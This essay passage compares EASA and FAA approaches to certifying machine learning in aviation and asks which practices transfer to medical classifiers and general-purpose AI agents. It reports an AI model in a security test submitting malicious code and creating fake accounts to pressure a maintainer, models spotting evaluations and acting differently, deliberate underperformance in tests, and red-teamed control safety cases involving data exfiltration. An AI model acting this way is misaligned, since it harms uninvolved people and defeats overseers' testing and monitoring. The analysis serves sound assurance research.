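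The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's aviation regulation so that these requirements "shall be taken into account" (as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu) whenever the European Commission makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The Act therefore does not impose the requirements directly on aircraft makers, which leaves EASA room to adapt them.

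In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. These include the articles on aerodromes, an area EASA had treated as outside Article 108 in its plan for the rules. An online guide, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, quotes a recital that calls the change a "technical correction" and leaves the existing aviation authorities in charge.

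EASA's framework is much broader than the draft standard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) lists the framework's four parts as trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. The standard mostly covers AI assurance, so even if EASA accepts it, applicants will need other methods for the rest.

The trustworthiness analysis includes ethics. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists topics such as unfair bias, the privacy of personal data and the risk that people lose skills they no longer practise. On human factors, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking how a system handles alerts, explanations and overrides, and whether the human's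 role is realistic when something goes wrong.

EASA also wants companies to monitor their systems in service. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the training-industry publisher Halldale, the agency says companies will have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can use. The proposal keeps EASA's earlier limits on criticality and on learning in service, which resemble the committee's.

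The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This conflicts with Level 2, where a system can make some decisions automatically under human oversight. Pilots have jobs at stake as well as safety, but they have good reason to worry that a system outside its operating domain may give a made-up answer without warning the crew.

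### The concept papers and MLEAP

EASA explores new subjects in its concept papers before it writes rules about them. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and is the basis for the current rulemaking. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, including operations where the human is remote or not present. EASA is already preparing guidance for systems that neither its first proposed rules nor the standard's first issue would cover.

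It is less clear what these documents took from MLEAP. EASA does not mention the project in its announcements of the NPA and Proposed Issue 3. In its September 2026 overview, EASA lists MLEAP alongside them and calls the project's topics "central to making AI assurance practicable for aviation", but does not say which results it has used. Issue 2 came out about two months before the project ended, so it could not have drawn on the final report. MLEAP's methods would fit most naturally in the acceptable means of compliance and guidance that EASA plans to publish with the rules.

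Bezzecchi and colleagues report that one objective in EASA's guidance calls for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises. MLEAP did not find satisfactory bounds for deep networks. If EASA keeps the objective and accepts only bounds calculated from the training data, applicants who use deep networks will be unable to meet it. EASA could avoid this by also accepting statistical tests on separate data.

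### What the FAA asks for

EASA began with general guidance and planned to approve products afterwards. The FAA started a few years later and is working in the reverse order. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA plans to use existing approval processes wherever they work and to learn from individual projects, starting with low-risk ones. Drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights can provide early experience. The agency will begin with "learned" AI, which no longer changes, rather than "learning" AI, which continues to. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the designers have to remain accountable.

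For anything new, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to agree on a method of showing compliance for that case. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a function that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins described the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance.

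Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can handle new machine-learning algorithms. That is a lot to conclude from one very favourable example, and one co-author, Cofer, works for Collins. The function is only DAL D, the pilot makes the decision, and engineers can check the output for any input against the original algorithm, which they could not do for a camera system. An issue paper also only records agreement on a method and does not certify the system.

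The FAA has told companies which characteristics of a trained model it cares about:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build the model.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operating domain, which is intended, and outside it, which is not.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of how wrong the model is when it makes predictions.
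- **Level of confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Applicants will have to write requirements in these terms and show that the deployed system meets them. This helps explain the FAA's complaint that the draft standard concentrates on the development process. Good training records won't make a model safe if the finished model has been tested badly.

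The two regulators' approaches are more alike than this complaint suggests. EASA also requires tests on independent data and checks of the installed model. The last item on the FAA's list is a property of the data, so the FAA faces the same difficulty measuring completeness that MLEAP did.

Companies still have a strong interest in common requirements, because they would otherwise have to prepare different evidence for each regulator. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that leaders of the two agencies will regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's repository, covers work that ended in 2024 and still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

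### Process objectives or an assurance case?

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an American industry research group, completed a study called AFE 87 in May 2020. The study concluded that traditional development assurance was not sufficient on its own, and the joint committee reached the same conclusion a year later. The institute's David Redman is now the document editor for EUROCAE's working group.

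The French DEEL project (Dependable and Explainable Learning) published its white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, in 2021. It starts from properties that a system should have, such as robustness, explainability and verifiability, and discusses the obstacles to showing that a system has them. This approach is closer to the FAA's list than to a sequence of development steps.

The University of York's AMLAS method, which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, is built around an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The work resembles the W-shaped process, but at each stage the developers also write down their claims, their evidence and why the evidence supports the claims. The joint committee considered both AMLAS and the DEEL paper when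 it wrote the standard, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, but it chose to set process objectives instead.

An assurance case can expose a weakness that a process objective might miss, as MLEAP's lightning-strike pictures illustrate. Altered copies of the pictures filled the gaps in a plot of the data. If an objective only required a company to assess completeness, the company could file the plot and an auditor could confirm that it had done the assessment. In an assurance case, the company would have to claim that the full plot means the pictures cover the damage its detector will meet in service. A reviewer could then object that the copies contain no new lightning strikes.

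This is the best argument for assurance cases, because learning assurance is weakest in linking its evidence to safety. DO-178C also leaves that link mostly unstated. Decades of safe flying give people some reason to trust it anyway, but nobody has comparable experience with neural networks.

The best argument for process objectives is that applicants write their own assurance cases and want them to succeed. Fixed objectives are the same for everyone, and a company can't substitute an argument for a required test. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

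A regulator can combine the two approaches. Fixed objectives suit checks with a clear answer, such as whether test pictures leaked into the training set. Where no reliable measurement exists, as with completeness, a company has to argue its case, whatever the standard calls it. MLEAP's researchers recommended something like this for data. Combining them only works if the regulator has people who can find flaws in an argument. EASA advises other authorities to work out what expertise, documents and test evidence they would need.

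## What can the assurance of AI outside aviation take from this work?

Aviation's approach rests on four practices that aren't specific to aircraft. Engineers declare an operational design domain, match the evidence to the possible harm, have data and learning checked independently, and reassess after each change. How well these practices transfer depends on the system. A classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays is similar to the camera systems that EASA and Daedalean worked on, but a general-purpose language-model agent, which takes instructions in ordinary language and carries out long tasks by running code and using websites, is very different.

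### Declaring an operational design domain

Aviation engineers use the declared domain to decide what data to collect, what to test and when the system should stop giving guidance. The idea came from self-driving cars, and Werner notes that the shipping and rail industries have adopted it too. Car makers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which the whole vehicle works, but EASA calls that the "operational domain". EASA uses "operational design domain" for a more detailed description of the conditions the machine learning constituent has to handle, including how often each one occurs.

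The developer of an X-ray classifier can write both descriptions, covering the patients' ages, the type of machine, the angle of the X-ray and how common pneumonia is among the people scanned. But the developer may miss an attribute that matters. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. Networks could also tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others, so a network could predict it partly by recognising the hospital. A developer who had listed "hospital" as part of the domain would have known to test the networks on X-rays from new hospitals.

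A developer can usefully list the agent's forbidden uses and the tools it may call. But the inputs include anything a user might type and anything on a web page, and nobody knows how often each kind will occur. Testers therefore can't draw the representative sample that the statistical argument behind learning assurance requires. Werner considers a single list of attributes infeasible even for aviation's different uses of AI.

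An agent can also leave its domain through its own actions, which a runway detector cannot do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that models took unsanctioned actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. In the worst case, Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, but declaring a test environment as the model's domain did not keep the model within it.

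### Matching evidence to harm

Development assurance levels concentrate effort where failures would do people the most harm, and they give a regulator a principled basis for refusing approval. For this reason, the draft EUROCAE/SAE standard covers nothing more critical than DAL C.

The same X-ray classifier could carry very different risks depending on how it is used. A miss delays the reading if the classifier only moves suspicious X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue, but it can kill if the classifier clears patients whom no doctor then looks at. A health regulator could allow the first use on modest evidence and refuse the second for now, much as aviation authorities distinguish between showing guidance to a pilot and feeding it to an autopilot.

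An agent can do many different jobs, so no single level fits it. EASA suggests a better starting point in its advice on AI tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but if they rely on unchecked outputs in a safety-related activity, they should qualify it to match the risk. A hospital could apply this rule now by letting an agent draft a medication schedule that a pharmacist checks line by line, but not letting it issue one. The rule's weakness is that people tend to check less carefully as a tool gets better, so the hospital would have to make sure the pharmacist still checks every line after a year of good results.

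Severity levels miss two other kinds of harm. The first is harm that accumulates. Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who have worked on critical systems for decades and helped introduce structured safety cases, warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that minor risks can become intolerable at vast scale. In a hypothetical case, an agent that gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations would do so a thousand times a day if it had a billion conversations daily.

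The other is harm without any malfunction. An agent that helps a criminal find a flaw in a company's network has worked as designed, so the failure analysis used to set a DAL would not identify this harm.

### Checking data and learning independently

The independent checkers in the W-shaped process mostly work for the applicant, but they can still catch test images that have leaked into the training data and metrics chosen because they make the results look better.

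This practice is the easiest one to adopt for a medical classifier. A hospital that took no part in the development can supply the test images, and several radiologists can label each one without seeing the classifier's answer. The radiologists will disagree about some images, and how often they disagree shows how much accuracy the test can measure.

Independent checkers of a language model face a much larger task. The training data is too big to inspect and mostly confidential. Many of the model's tasks also lack an agreed right answer. Bloomfield and Rushby say in a later paper that for work such as correspondence or research, people recognise a correct result only when they see it. A computer can check some other work, for example by verifying a mathematical proof or running tests on code, although code that passes its tests can still contain a security hole.

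Another difficulty is that some language models notice that they are being tested. Aviation has never had to consider this, because a runway detector cannot distinguish a certification flight from an ordinary one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

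That figure measures suspicion, and a model that suspects a test could still behave as it otherwise would, as Anthropic trains its models to do. But the company's own audit suggests that suspicion sometimes affects their choices. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which way those choices went or how much they changed the results, and cheema is right that readers need this to interpret the rest of the audit.

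Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent does something harmful in one real task out of 1,000 but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects 96% of tests. If evaluators run 5,000 tests, only 200 go unsuspected, so the chance of seeing no harm is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If the agent behaved in every test as it does in real use, that chance would be 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The evaluators would probably report a clean record, and running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to correct it. In aviation's terms, the test set is no longer representative, because the model itself behaves differently when it suspects a test.

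### Reassessing after each change

EASA and Daedalean required engineers to check a model again after compressing it for the aircraft's computer. Any change can invalidate the evidence, so the certificate covers one configuration.

Medical regulators have a practical version of this for learned systems. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer include in its application a plan for the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. This suits an X-ray classifier that is retrained once or twice a year, provided its makers keep collecting new test images. If they reuse the old ones for every version, they will gradually fit the model to the test.

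Developers replace general-purpose models every few months, so the evidence about them is hard to keep current. On 9 November, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its assessment of Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. Its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot of the model. A strict aviation auditor would ask what had changed between the snapshot and the release, and whether each change could affect the findings.

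A further problem for a company that builds on someone else's model is that the supplier may update the model, and the company itself will keep changing the instructions and tools around it. The company can insist on a fixed version, keep a set of test tasks and rerun them after every change. Rerunning tests costs much less for software agents than for aircraft, at least when a computer can mark the tasks.

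### Can developers assure the application instead?

Most of the trouble with the agent comes from trying to assure the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should concentrate on using AI safely instead of trying to make "safe AI". They cite aviation as a precedent. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings and not in its code.

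Their method treats the learned component as untrusted and adds a guard, a simpler component that checks its outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. One example is the planned ACAS Xu controller, which falls back on the original tables where the neural networks disagree with them.

The argument is strongest in a case like an agent that handles refunds for a shop. A few lines of ordinary software can limit each refund to €50, restrict refunds to the customer's own orders and allow only one per order. The shop can then calculate the most it could lose on an order without knowing how the language model works, whether it can detect that it is being tested or when its supplier last replaced it. These limits turn an open domain into a narrow one, so all four practices apply again.

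The method works only when someone can write the safe limits as a rule that ordinary software can check. A programming agent needs permission to write code, and no simple rule separates a good change from one with a hidden flaw. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that some guards need AI themselves, for example to perceive the surroundings, and they look for ways to reduce how much that AI must be trusted.

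Developers now commonly use one advanced model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. But AISI found that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The two models may also fail in the same cases. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks and its monitor misses one harmful action in 100, the rate of undetected harmful actions is one in 100,000 tasks only if the failures are independent. If the monitor misses the same actions that the agent gets wrong, the rate stays close to one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn engineers never to assume independence.

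So the reply holds for agents with narrow permissions and checkable results, a large and commercially important class, but not yet for agents that people value because they can do almost anything. Bloomfield and Rushby would give the second group less priority, since in 2025 they considered an AI takeover a remote threat and attention to it a distraction. AISI's incident makes the model's own conduct harder to disregard. During a cybersecurity test, the model attacked a software project and targeted people who had nothing to do with the test.

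### Safety cases for advanced models

Researchers on advanced AI have adopted the assurance case more readily than aviation's process objectives, perhaps because they don't yet know what the objectives should be. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US defence department's principles for AI, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while operating "within its defined scope". This scope corresponds to the operational domain in aviation, and it is the hardest part of the definition to specify for a general-purpose model.

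*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an advanced AI model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from inability resembles ordinary testing, and it gets weaker as models become more capable. It also fails if a model deliberately performs badly in tests.

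The argument from control is more reliable when models can recognise tests. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out data. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, builds versions of the agent that try to do this, and the developers measure how often the safeguards catch them. The evidence concerns the safeguards, so it doesn't depend on the agent behaving naturally during the test. The developers still have to show that the red team tried as skilfully as the real agent could, and nobody can be sure of that when the agent is better at the task than its testers.

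Bloomfield and Rushby support safety cases but find that AI developers use them with too little scepticism. They want each case to include "defeaters", which are written doubts about any step. The people writing the case have to refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Adopting this practice takes little effort, and "the model may have recognised our tests" would be a good first defeater for any language model.

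### Standards as a route out of aviation

Some lessons from aviation are already reaching other industries through international standards. Numalis edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural-network robustness, which any industry can use and which includes a part on formal methods. Both what the company learned from aviation and its commercial preference for formal methods can therefore reach makers of medical devices or cars without EASA's involvement.

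However, Galibert and colleagues found that the ISO/IEC standards tend to use "robustness" for what EASA separates into stability and robustness, because the standards define it as maintaining performance under any conditions.

This could mislead a buyer. Suppose the maker of an X-ray classifier shows that small changes in brightness do not alter its answers. Under the ISO/IEC usage, the maker can call this evidence of robustness. A hospital that had read EASA's guidance might take it to mean that the classifier also copes with a badly positioned patient or a metal implant, which nobody has tested. Galibert and colleagues say the two vocabularies otherwise match fairly well across the life cycle of a model, so the maker can prevent this confusion by stating which inputs the test covered.

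### How much does aviation's record prove?

People who recommend aviation as a model usually start from its safety record. Higgins, a researcher at the University of North Dakota, attributes that record to shared data and cooperation (*Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*). Anyone in the system can file an anonymous report without fear of punishment, and analysts search the reports for the precursors of accidents. Researchers at MIT have made a similar case for health care (MIT Jameel Clinic, *Stratospheric safety standards*).

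For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt interviewed practitioners and found little sign that competition was pushing aviation companies to cut corners on AI, according to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020). Companies were trying AI first in maintenance, route planning and decision support. An accident frightens passengers away from every airline, so companies avoid competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. Hunt recommended shared standards and sharing more information about failures.

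AI companies have weaker reasons to behave this way. Their customers don't necessarily leave after an accident, and the victims may not be customers. Hunt's advice to begin with less critical uses is sound, but people start using a general-purpose model for critical and trivial tasks at the same time.

A more serious objection is that paperwork alone did not produce aviation's safety record. By Higgins's count, about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents, and investigations of many of those deaths led to changes in design and training. AI has no comparable history. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, warn that even in aviation, new kinds of aircraft may hide "unknown unknowns". AISI's published report on the July incident, followed by separate analyses from AISI and Anthropic, is a promising imitation of accident investigation,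 but it covers one event in which nobody was hurt, and no law required it.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the usual counterexample to aviation's good reputation. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS significantly more powerful during development without sending the FAA certification documents that detailed the change. Key FAA certification engineers did not know the extent of the change.

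Three of the four practices failed here: the judgement of severity, the independent check and the reassessment after a change. Bloomfield and Rushby add that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its specification. The failures came earlier, when people worked out what could go wrong and what the system should therefore do. Learning assurance mostly repairs the later steps for neural networks. Someone who copies it for a hospital or an AI company, without copying the hazard analysis, will be copying the part of aviation's process that already worked.

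The regulators' response also counts in aviation's favour. China's regulator grounded the aircraft within a day of the second crash, EASA followed and the FAA came last. The fleet stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Several authorities had the legal power to act without waiting for Boeing or each other.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work on the premises. The METR team can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each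 works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In one respect this goes further than aviation, whose regulators mostly audit records that the applicant has prepared. It also improved on METR's earlier access. For its September look at Mythos 5.2, METR had outside access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could then review and edit the summary. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal material. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that these redactions were made, and did. Aviation companies also keep their certification data confidential, but a public authority has seen the data and signed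 a decision.

The embedded evaluators have no decision-making power. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges the ties. Its openness about the redactions is some evidence that it will publish things a company would prefer to leave out, but the objection about authority stands, because METR can't withhold a certificate or take a model out of service.

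The 737 MAX suggests how such an arrangement might go wrong. The Boeing staff who held powers delegated by the FAA were checking their own employer. METR's staff have the advantage of not working for the company they check, but the FAA could at least take back the powers it had delegated. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could publish that view, but Anthropic would decide how to respond.
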